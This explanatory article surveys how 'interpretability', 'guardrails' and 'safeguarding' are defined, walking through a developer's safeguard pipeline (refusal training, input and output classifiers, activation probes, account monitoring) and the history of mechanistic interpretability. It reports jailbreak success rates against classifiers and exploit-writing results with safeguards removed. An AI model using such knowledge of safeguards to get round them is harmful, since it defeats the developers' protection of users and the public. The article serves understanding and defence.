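# How interpretability, guardrails and safeguarding are defined and used in AI research, industry and policy

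## What the four terms refer to

Researchers, companies and governments use all four terms when they discuss how to make artificial intelligence safe. Interpretability is the effort to understand what an AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does, though some authors use the word for a property of the model that makes this possible. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies a model's internals. In software, a guardrail checks or restricts a model's inputs, outputs or actions. The word also refers to rules about how people may build or use AI. Safeguarding can mean applying safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent or reduce harm. In British public services, it means protecting children and vulnerable adults.

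No authority sets the meanings of these terms for the whole field, and one piece of software often has several names. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, returned its model Fable 5 to service with a new filter against a known attack. Poireault (2026) reported the return in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic seldom uses the word "guardrails" for such filters and classes them as "safeguards".

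### One request, step by step

A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that Fable, the version open to everyone, should block requests to find security flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most companies ship their software. Such a request might come from a firm checking a product it has bought or from an intruder. Fable can help if the user supplies readable source code instead, because Anthropic regards searching for flaws in compiled programs as more typical of attackers.

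The developer settles part of the outcome during training, before the message arrives. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Developers also train the model to refuse, adjusting the weights further so that it tends to decline harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its model GPT-6 Astra declines a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as a possible high risk.

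Companies label this training differently. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists new training methods and new guardrails, such as blocklists and automated systems, under separate headings. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) includes influencing the model's training among the Safeguards team's jobs. This training does not count as interpretability, since a developer can train a model to refuse requests without knowing which weights produce the refusal.

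Developers also write a usage policy, which sets rules for users but does not itself prevent misuse. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the British government's AI Security Institute advises developers to turn these rules into requirements for their technology. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model", which a tester can check.

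The message may first go through an input check, usually a classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories such as harmful and harmless, and it is often a trained model itself. In the Anthropic design that *Exstill* (2026) summarises, one classifier screens the user's message and another screens the reply. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples it generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. A simpler check for uploaded images computes a short code, called a hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of known child abuse images.

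When a message is flagged, Anthropic can steer the answer away from harm by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply entirely. People commonly use both "guardrail" and "safeguard" for checks at this point. OpenAI lists hash-matching as a guardrail, while at Anthropic it is part of the Safeguards team's work.

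The model then splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with the model's weights to produce new intermediate numbers, called activations. Every message produces new activations, while the weights stay the same for all users. Engineers can print out all the activations and still not know what they represent, and interpretability starts from that problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. It reserves "mechanistic" for the study of the internal mechanisms behind the behaviour.

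A check can operate here too, using a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input where the input check took text. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic. Code attached to chosen layers copies out the activations for each token as the model generates its reply. A probe in the path of generation can stop the request before the next token appears. A probe outside that path can only observe and report, and if it falls behind, it drops data to avoid delaying the user. According to Anthropic, a probe in Fable 5.1 screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. The compiled program would very probably get no further than this step.

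Most of the terms apply at this step. Probes developed within interpretability research, where, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as the length of a sentence. Anthropic lists its probe under "mitigations" and calls the whole arrangement a safeguard. Researchers disagree about whether probing is also mechanistic, and Barez and colleagues list it separately from mechanistic methods in their overview of the field.

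If the model does write a reply, an output check can scan it before or while the user sees it. Not all systems follow this sequence of input check, computation and output check. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses exchange classifiers, which assess the question and answer together. What the user receives after a block also varies. On most interfaces, flagged requests to Fable 5.1 go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, which answers instead. When it launched the original Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Builders of separate checking software tend to prefer the word "guardrail". *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses it for a component that allows or blocks each interaction and records the decision, the policy version and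 the time taken.

The request can have consequences after the conversation ends. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns across an account, because some misuse shows only in aggregate. It may then warn the user or close the account. The AI Security Institute has terms that cover these measures. It uses "system safeguards" for measures that keep a person with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, and "access safeguards" for measures that keep a threat actor out altogether. "Guardrail" is a less natural term for closing an account, though Anthropic writes that what it learns from studying traffic can inform the guardrails it builds. The same Anthropic page ends with a reference to "safeguarding AI use". A British teacher would take "safeguarding" to mean child protection, and of all the checks in this example, only the comparison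 of image hashes comes close to that meaning.

### Understanding a model and restricting it

The names overlap, but their uses divide fairly consistently into two kinds. Interpretability produces explanations of what a model computes, which may be right or wrong. Guardrails and safeguards restrict behaviour or reduce harm, and people judge them by how much harm they fail to prevent and by the drawbacks of the restrictions.

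Neither implies the other. A filter, for example, can work on a model that nobody understands. *Exstill* reports that in Anthropic's evaluation of its first constitutional classifiers, the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) fell from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and that running the system took 23.7% more computation. None of these figures depends on knowing why Claude would have answered a given jailbreak, because the classifiers handle the text going in and coming out. They could be used with a model whose developers had never examined its activations. The real situation is not far from that, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, people design the procedure by which a model learns but do not specify what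 it learns.

Even building a probe, which reads a model's internals, requires less understanding of them than one might expect. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, researchers trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, using labels from an existing classifier. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds the results to score how harmful an exchange looks. Training finds multipliers that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones, and nobody has to explain why the activations differ. The researchers then evaluated the probe as they would a filter, by the share of attacks that got past it, and found that it performed nearly as well as separate classifiers that read the text.

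Probes were attractive largely because they add very little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, cites several studies in which probes run first, before a classifier that needs more computation. *Exstill* puts the overhead of Anthropic's newer system at roughly 1% of computation.

Understanding a model also does not restrict what it does. Researchers have studied in detail how very small networks add numbers, and that knowledge places no limit on the networks. Among commercial models, Fable and Mythos come close to a controlled comparison. In version 5.1 the two have identical weights, so any discovery about the weights of one applies to the other. They differ in their safeguards, which Anthropic relaxes in Mythos for vetted users. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model known crashes in the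 Firefox browser and asks for working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 in 250 attempts. Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.1, because its classifiers consistently flag such tasks and Opus 4.8 takes over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 4.8 produced 22 in 250 on that test. Fable 5.1 would therefore succeed about one time in eleven, and its lower rate is not due to any difference in how well the two models are understood. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current versions.

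A company that reports strong safeguards has therefore not shown that it understands its model, nor does good interpretability research show that a company's product is hard to misuse. Understanding may still help people build better restrictions. Barez and colleagues organise their whole survey around whether it does, which suggests that the definitions alone don't settle the question.

### Where a definition comes from

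Much of the disagreement over these terms depends on what kind of definition each side has in mind. Philosophy Pages, an online reference work, separates lexical definitions, which report how a community already uses a word, more or less accurately, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning. Open Textbooks' *The act of defining* (2015) describes a stipulative definition as a statement of what the writer intends to mean, with no claim about what anyone else means. Research papers mostly use stipulative definitions. For example, the AI Security Institute defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by leading AI developers to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. It is free to limit the term this way, and readers need only keep that limit in mind.

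A definition in a law or a standard also reflects a decision about where to draw a line, but it applies to other people whether or not they agree with it. In a book on definition, David Hitchcock gives the example of an official who drafts a labour survey and must decide which people without paid work to label unemployed. Someone who dislikes the wording is still classified by it. Similarly, a company may use "interpretability" as it pleases in its research papers, but it must use a statute's definition when showing that it has complied with that statute.

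*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, includes a glossary after its conclusion. No one is obliged to follow a glossary's definitions, and readers often cannot tell whether an entry describes how specialists generally use a term or only sets its meaning within one document.

Many documents don't define these terms, so the reader has to infer their meaning from use. Anthropic writes in its system cards that a "helpful-only" version of a model, which exists during training, includes no safeguards. If that version lacks safeguards because it hasn't been trained to refuse, then refusal training must count as a safeguard. This inference is reasonable, but it could be wrong because people write loosely. For example, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place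 and none in another. An inferred meaning is therefore more reliable when it fits dozens of sentences than when it rests on one.

The kind of definition matters most when two definitions conflict. One paper might stipulate that a guardrail is anything that limits a model's replies, including training, and another that it is only software outside the model. Suppose a user sends the request about the compiled program, no filter fires, and the model itself declines. A guardrail stopped the request under the first definition but not under the second, and people using the two definitions could disagree about this while agreeing on every line of the server's log. No experiment would settle their disagreement. If they disagreed instead about whether a classifier stops 95% of jailbreaks or 60%, and meant the same thing by "jailbreak", more testing could show that one of them was wrong. The Internet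 Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a familiar example from astronomy, in which a new definition of "planet" disqualified Pluto although Pluto itself had not changed.

Stipulated definitions are still open to criticism. The encyclopedia credits the new definition of "planet" with keeping much of the earlier usage while being far clearer, and a definition that did neither would be poor. The choice of definition can also change what an assessment covers, so two reviewers could both call a company's safeguards sufficient after examining different things. The AI Security Institute's guidance leaves out security measures against the theft of a model, whereas Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists controls against the theft of weights among the company's protections against chemical and biological misuse.

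Disagreements over a word sometimes also involve a factual question. Researchers who refuse to call probes mechanistic may do so because they think probes often pick up information the model never uses. Whether that is true of a given model doesn't depend on what the probe is called, and researchers can test it by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

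## Interpretability and explainability in research papers

Researchers were disputing the meaning of "interpretability" years before chatbots became popular. The models they had in mind mostly made predictions about people, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan or a patient would survive pneumonia, and critics wanted reasons for the predictions. Explainability is the capacity to give such reasons. Some authors treat it as a synonym for interpretability, and others contrast the two. If a bank uses a neural network to reject applicants and sends each one a list of reasons, its system is therefore interpretable under some papers' definitions but not under others.

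### Definitions in the main papers

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, began with the dictionary and defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or to present it "in understandable terms". Because this definition includes explaining, explainability cannot be a separate property under it. They proposed judging explanations by how well people can use them. In one test, a person reads an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In another, the person works out what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. These tests work the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or an account produced afterwards. The definition depends heavily on the word "explanation", which they conceded had no settled formal definition.

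In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers were using "interpretability" for several distinct properties. Some concern transparency, meaning how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can carry out its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. Lipton contrasted these with post-hoc interpretability, the useful information that people extract from a trained model, often without learning how it works. For example, a diagnostic model might point to similar past cases.

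A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Linear models multiply each input by a weight and add the results. Lipton points out that nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow, though many people regard linear models as interpretable by nature. Weights can also mislead, since the weight linking vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity. Humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, so they are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, if at all. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify the sense.

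Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguished interpretable from "explainable" machine learning and argued against using the latter for decisions with serious consequences. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. "Explainable" machine learning usually meant building a second model to approximate the black box. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, and provides its own explanation. Rudin thought the details of a good form vary too much between domains for an all-purpose definition.

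Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use it in place of the original. An explanation that matches the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its user cannot tell which cases those are. Even when its predictions match, the explanation may use different features from the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. However, age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a tool that used only those two could have produced the same pattern. Rudin would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

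This argument is strongest where a simple model performs just as well. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. The argument is weaker for language models, which have no such substitute. In *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. They add that many modern models have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

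Other authors use "interpretability" for a model's internals and "explainability" for its outputs. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, quote a 2018 definition in which the goal of interpretability is to describe a system's internals in an understandable way. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines explainability as the ability to give a reason for a specific output after the fact. The paper's system passes information through several modules, each of which outputs a justification for its classification, and ends in a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. Its developers call the tree interpretable, but not the whole system. They did not evaluate the quality of the justifications, so under their definition a system can be explainable before anyone has checked whether its reasons are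 good.

The broadest definition of interpretability includes any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system. It covers measuring a model's accuracy on new examples and searching for inputs that fool it. The reason for this breadth is that an engineer who needs to fix a model should use whatever works, and a narrow definition may lead researchers to favour elaborate studies of internals over simple checks. However, a definition this broad doesn't distinguish interpretability from ordinary testing.

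### One loan application, two models

Suppose that a lender knows three things about each applicant: yearly income in thousands of dollars, debt as a percentage of income, and the number of late payments. It lends to anyone who scores at least 50 on this rule:

score = 40 + income − 0.5 × debt − 10 × late payments

An applicant earns $40,000, owes half that amount and has paid late twice. The score is 40 + 40 − 25 − 20 = 35, so the lender rejects the application. The applicant can see from the rule that cutting the debt to 20% of income would add 15 points, just enough for approval. Real lenders use similar models. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which also gives each input a weight.

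Even this rule needs some care, because its inputs depend on one another. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that weights are a poor guide to an input's contribution in such cases. Here a pay rise of $10,000 adds 10 points for income and another 5 for debt, because the same debt falls from 50% of income to 40%. The applicant would then get the loan.

Now suppose that the lender switches to a neural network. A commercial one could have thousands of weights or many more, but two intermediate values are enough to show what changes:

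A = income − debt, or 0 if the result is negative

B = debt + 10 × late payments − 40, or 0 if the result is negative

score = 40 + A − B

For the same applicant, A is 0 because 40 − 50 is negative, and B is 50 + 20 − 40 = 30. The score is 10, so the lender again says no.

To explain the decision afterwards, the lender can use feature attribution, a family of methods that divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. A popular one, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. In a simple version, the lender picks a reference applicant who earns $60,000, has debts of 20% of income and has never paid late, and whom the network scores at 80. The lender then replaces the reference applicant's details with the real applicant's, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the score. Since the order can affect these changes, the lender averages each detail's effect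 over all six orders.

| Order of replacement | Income | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, late payments | −20 | −30 | −20 |
| Income, late payments, debt | −20 | −50 | 0 |
| Debt, income, late payments | −10 | −40 | −20 |
| Debt, late payments, income | −10 | −40 | −20 |
| Late payments, income, debt | −20 | −50 | 0 |
| Late payments, debt, income | −10 | −60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−15** | **−45** | **−10** |

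The averages add up to −70, exactly the gap between the two applicants' scores. They also correctly show that debt is the main problem, since cutting it to 20% would by itself raise the score to 60.

The other figures are easier to misread. A clean payment record would have been worth 20 points, but an applicant might conclude from the figure of 10 that it would have been worth only 10. That figure is the average of 20, for the orders in which debt has already risen, and 0, for the orders in which it has not. This mismatch could not happen with the scoring rule, because each of its inputs contributes separately and all six orders give the same figures.

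A different attribution method can also give a different answer. Gradient-based methods measure how the output responds to small changes in each input. With debt held at 50%, a slightly higher income leaves A at 0 and the score at 10, so the gradient for income is zero, whereas the Shapley value was −15. Both figures are correct, but the Shapley value compares the applicant with a richer person, while the gradient compares them with someone almost identical. A rejected applicant who asks whether income mattered could therefore be told yes or no, depending on the method. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that feature-based explanations have no agreed formal definition, and that methods for the same problem sometimes contradict each other.

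The next table applies the definitions to both models, on the assumption that the network is too large for anyone to follow.

| Definition | Scoring rule | Large network with attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim: understandable to a human | Interpretable, which includes explainable | The same, if people do well in tests with the attribution |
| Lipton: several properties | Simulatable and decomposable; algorithmically transparent if a well-understood procedure set the weights | Interpretable only in the post-hoc sense |
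| Rudin: restricted form | Interpretable, and its own explanation | Not interpretable; "explainable" only in a usage that Rudin considers misleading |
| Internals against outputs | Both | Explainable only |
| Any method that yields new knowledge | Interpretable | Interpretable, and would be with accuracy tests alone |

Under Lipton's definition, the two-value network above is in the same category as the scoring rule because it is small enough for a person to work through in a minute, even though it is a neural network.

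If applicants used the attribution successfully in an experiment, the result would be evidence about Rudin's factual claim that after-the-fact explanations mislead people, though Rudin could still decline to call the network interpretable.

### Interpretability as a means to an end

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the word is worth defining. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as a small number of inputs, captures it. People who complain about black boxes usually have a further goal, such as getting a justification for a decision or an assurance against discrimination. When they ask for interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook the others. For example, a lender worried that its neural network discriminates could compare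 rejection rates for similar applicants from different groups, without examining the network's weights.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, are persuaded that other solutions exist but deny that this is a reason to give up on a definition, particularly when so many authors confuse interpretability with explainability and understanding. They start from accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. One account holds that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Adding more laws makes the deduction harder to follow, but it remains an explanation. The lender's network is therefore already explainable, however large it is, because its weights and the applicant's details together entail the score. People may still not understand the explanation, and whether they do depends partly on who they are. The paper defines interpretation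 as turning an explanation into a more understandable one, and feature attribution would be an example. This nearly reverses the division between internals and outputs, under which a large network becomes explainable only when someone supplies a reason.

Their account answers the objection that the word cannot have a precise meaning. But it does not show that a more understandable explanation would help the lender detect discrimination, which was Krishnan's more practical point.

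Doshi-Velez and Kim offer a better answer to that point. They had already described interpretability as a way of checking for other things, such as fairness and safety, and they accept that some systems do not need it, including those that sort mail by postal code. In their view, interpretability is needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system, and so cannot write a test for it. Lipton describes such a case. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The records supported this because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had been protecting them. Checking the predictions against the same records would only have confirmed the pattern. Krishnan's advice therefore suits cases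 in which people know beforehand what to test for, and is weaker when nobody has thought of the danger.

### What fifteen specialists meant by the words

The people who write definitions of these terms may not be typical of those who use them at work. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who had worked with language software and with methods for explaining it. They approached 94 experts, whom they found through their own contacts, referrals and online searches, and held the interviews between December 2023 and September 2024. Among other things, they asked each participant to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and to say how they differ.

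Seven of the 15 participants said that the terms were interchangeable. Ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of any particular output. Ten tied explainability to the model's outputs and decisions, in one participant's words "regardless of the model's inner workings and process". At least two of the seven who called the terms interchangeable therefore still associated interpretability with the model itself, and at least two associated explainability with its outputs. Even participants who used the terms interchangeably tended to regard explainability as the broader term and interpretability as the more technical one.

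The researchers also found that practitioners in industry used simpler and more consistent terminology than academics, who may absorb more conflicting definitions because they read more of them. Both groups had similar motives, chiefly to justify a model's decisions and earn users' trust. Most participants thought that common definitions were important, and several experts named the lack of them as an obstacle to using explanations in practice. Eleven of the 15 participants said that the methods they used, most often SHAP, did not meet their needs.

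The comparison between groups is the least reliable of these findings. The paper's list of participants has ten people from industry and five from universities, but the discussion of limitations gives the numbers as nine and six. With so few academics, one or two unusual answers could account for the greater variety. All the interviews were in English, which could matter in a study of two near-synonyms because several participants came from countries where English is not the main language. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from their percentages, but they found that the later interviews raised no new themes. The study is therefore better evidence of which meanings people use than of how common each one is.

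### Why many machine-learning authors dropped the distinction

Researchers use the two terms interchangeably partly for convenience. In their survey, Mumuni and Mumuni define an interpretable model as one whose workings are apparent from its structure, and explainability as providing explicit descriptions of what led to a decision. They then say they will use the terms "loosely and interchangeably", which they describe as common in the literature. Dhaini and colleagues document the confusion between the terms, but use "explainability" for both in the rest of their paper for simplicity.

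A change in the models probably mattered more. The traditional distinction combined two contrasts, one between a model's internals and its outputs, and the other between a model that people can read directly and an account they produce later. The two coincide for a short scoring rule, because anyone who reads the weights is looking at the internals and needs no later account. They conflict when a researcher traces the activations of a large language model. The researcher is studying internals, which most of the interviewees would call interpretability, but is also producing an account, after training, of a model that nobody designed to be readable, which Rudin would call explaining a black box. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc method of explainable AI.

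Many researchers now express the difference with adjectives. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines interpretability as the study of explaining models in terms humans understand. It distinguishes an "intrinsic" paradigm, whose supporters believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, from a "post-hoc" paradigm, whose supporters believe that black boxes can be explained too. Both sides want explanations that are faithful, meaning true to the model's behaviour. The difference is clear when writers keep the adjectives, but titles and search terms often omit them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, complains that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for the researchers who wrote the survey.

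Papers from 2026 show little agreement on how the two terms relate. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a way to describe how people generate explanations, identifies three positions in the literature. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable. Others hold that explainable models are automatically interpretable, although an interpretable model may not yield a valid explanation. The rest use the words interchangeably. Zhong proposes another distinction, in which interpretability is the degree to which an observer can make sense of something and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it. In the loan example, an analyst would interpret the attribution, the rejection letter would explain the decision, and the applicant would have to interpret the letter. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability"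 in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) also treats the terms separately, with a chapter on each. It discusses a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, and another between explainability and adaptability.

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from recent meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined their goal. Most definitions of interpretability and explainability refer to human understanding, but 11% of the papers included a study with users, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness.

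These figures are approximate. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). An error rate of about one in eight matters little for a figure of 77% but a lot for one of 11%. The figures also combine two fields that the paper itself distinguishes. It uses "explainable AI" for post-hoc methods, as opposed to interpretable models, but the team had to search for both "explainable" and "interpretable" to avoid missing relevant work. About half of the papers it collected were presented as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only about a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes.

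The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 71% had used feature attribution in a recent project, and they named 16 different techniques. Of all respondents, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and about the same share said explanations had helped them significantly. Some people may belong to both groups, which is a reason for some caution about the reported benefits. The team acknowledges that people who like these methods may have been more willing to respond.

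### Why clinical authors want it back

In a hospital, claims of interpretability and explainability can require different evidence. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) review AI systems that analyse images of tissue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They want separate definitions because developers have to document how they validated a system, researchers have to compare methods across studies, and regulators ask what a claim about a model means. If a company tells a regulator that its cancer detector is "interpretable", the regulator needs to know whether to examine the detector itself or some additional output.

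Their definitions follow from that need. A model is interpretable if a pathologist can understand its reasoning directly from its structure or ordinary outputs, as with a model that grades a tumour from the size of cell nuclei, the number of dividing cells and the density of glands. Explainability requires faithful and suitable evidence alongside the output, such as a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. The heatmap also needs testing, for instance to check that it reflects what the model does and stays stable when the laboratory changes its scanner or tissue stain.

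The review also separates two questions that people tend to conflate when judging an explanation. "Causal validity" concerns whether the highlighted region influences the prediction, which a tester can check by covering that region and running the model again. "Causability" concerns whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. Suppose a heatmap highlights the edge of the slide, and covering the edge changes the prediction. The heatmap has causal validity but low causability, and together the two results reveal a faulty model, which a single rating of "explainable" would have hidden.

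Researchers who have restored the distinction still disagree on where to draw it. Innani and colleagues say they follow Lipton, but Lipton used "interpretability" for both transparency and post-hoc explanation. Their definition counts a complex network as interpretable at the level of its output if it produces something a pathologist can inspect, such as an outline of every nucleus. Rudin's definition would exclude that network, because a doctor who can see that the outlines are right still does not know how the network drew them.

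Clinicians also disagree about how much explainability should count towards approval. In their review, Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered AI tools for finding biomarkers, the measurable signs that help doctors choose a treatment. The panel classed good performance and the ability to work on new data as essential, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, that explainability contributes strongly to trust but is not always strictly necessary.

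## Mechanistic interpretability and the dispute over the word mechanistic

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while at OpenAI, to distinguish one way of studying image classifiers from the use of saliency maps, which was what interpretability mostly meant in computer vision at the time. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a classification, usually by applying the gradient method from the loan example to an image. Many researchers had begun to distrust these maps. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the model's parameters, and another in which some methods reacted to input changes that did not affect the model.

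Olah's group studied circuits instead. A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that carry out a recognisable task. In one image classifier, the group found that the network detected cars by combining components that responded to windows, wheels and car bodies. This circuit shows how the network uses a wheel to detect a car, while a saliency map might show only that the pixels around the wheel mattered.

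*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of the term. It first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers, which began in March 2020 and aimed to understand neurons' "mechanistic implementations" in terms of their weights. Olah has since confirmed more than once that the name was meant to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods.

Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic and began to study transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues there gave mechanistic interpretability its first explicit definition, as the attempt to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

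The same group soon described induction heads, an example of what such work produces. Given the text "ABABA", a language model tends to predict "B". Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Some of these heads locate an earlier "A" and work with others that attend to the token after it, "B". This explanation specifies particular components and what each contributes to the prediction.

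### Four uses of the word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". Two are technical, about what the researchers did, and two are cultural, about who the researchers are.

The narrow technical definition covers research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (causes) into others (effects), and these variables include the network's intermediate activations. The definition excludes tests that compare only inputs and outputs, and studies of activations that report correlations without changing anything. Some researchers favour an even narrower version that requires a complete causal pathway from input to output. The induction heads explanation fails that test because it leaves out how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier tokens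 to its final prediction. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most early work labelled mechanistic would fail it too.

Under the broad technical definition, any research that describes a model's weights or activations is mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that the drift towards this meaning was inevitable, since nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts. Later definitions also allowed this broad meaning. The organisers of a 2024 workshop on the subject said that reverse engineering "often" involves examining weights and activations, and did not say which methods were acceptable.

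The narrow cultural definition covers any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method. Two teams could therefore run the same experiment with only one of them doing mechanistic interpretability. The researcher Jacob Andreas remarked in 2024 that the distinction seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network. The broad cultural definition applies the term to all research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

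### How two communities produced the drift

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing neural networks since at least 2016. They started a popular workshop on the subject in 2018, and their main conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. They trained probes, mapped attention and looked for neurons that responded to sentiment or grammar, and some of them checked their findings with causal interventions. Saliency maps were never their main tool, so Olah's contrast described computer vision, which then dominated machine learning. In 2020, over three times as many ICML papers cited the main vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences.

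NLP researchers were already pursuing similar goals when the circuits researchers turned to language in 2021. Many who followed the circuits researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They came because of arguments that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models might reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on forums such as LessWrong, where many people discuss AI safety. Some opposed formal publication for fear of speeding up the development of dangerous systems. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know that this community was growing, and its members could take the NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

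The two groups clashed once the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences. NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. One NLP researcher, Yonatan Belinkov, wrote that a paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant work.

By then, no technical test separated the groups. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic. He did not count ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model, even though ROME uses activation patching and he credited the ROME paper with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that two other teams had applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020. Members of the community also returned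 to gradient-based attribution, although Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to exclude such methods.

Finally, NLP researchers adopted the label themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe say researchers did so partly because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and charities were giving millions of dollars in grants for it.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this history than for others. Olah's own statements support the account of how the term was coined. The account of the clash relies largely on social media posts, and Saphra and Wiegreffe assigned papers to a community based on the lead authors' backgrounds and contacts. Their examples show that people use the term in the cultural senses, but they did not count how often.

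### Three later attempts at a boundary

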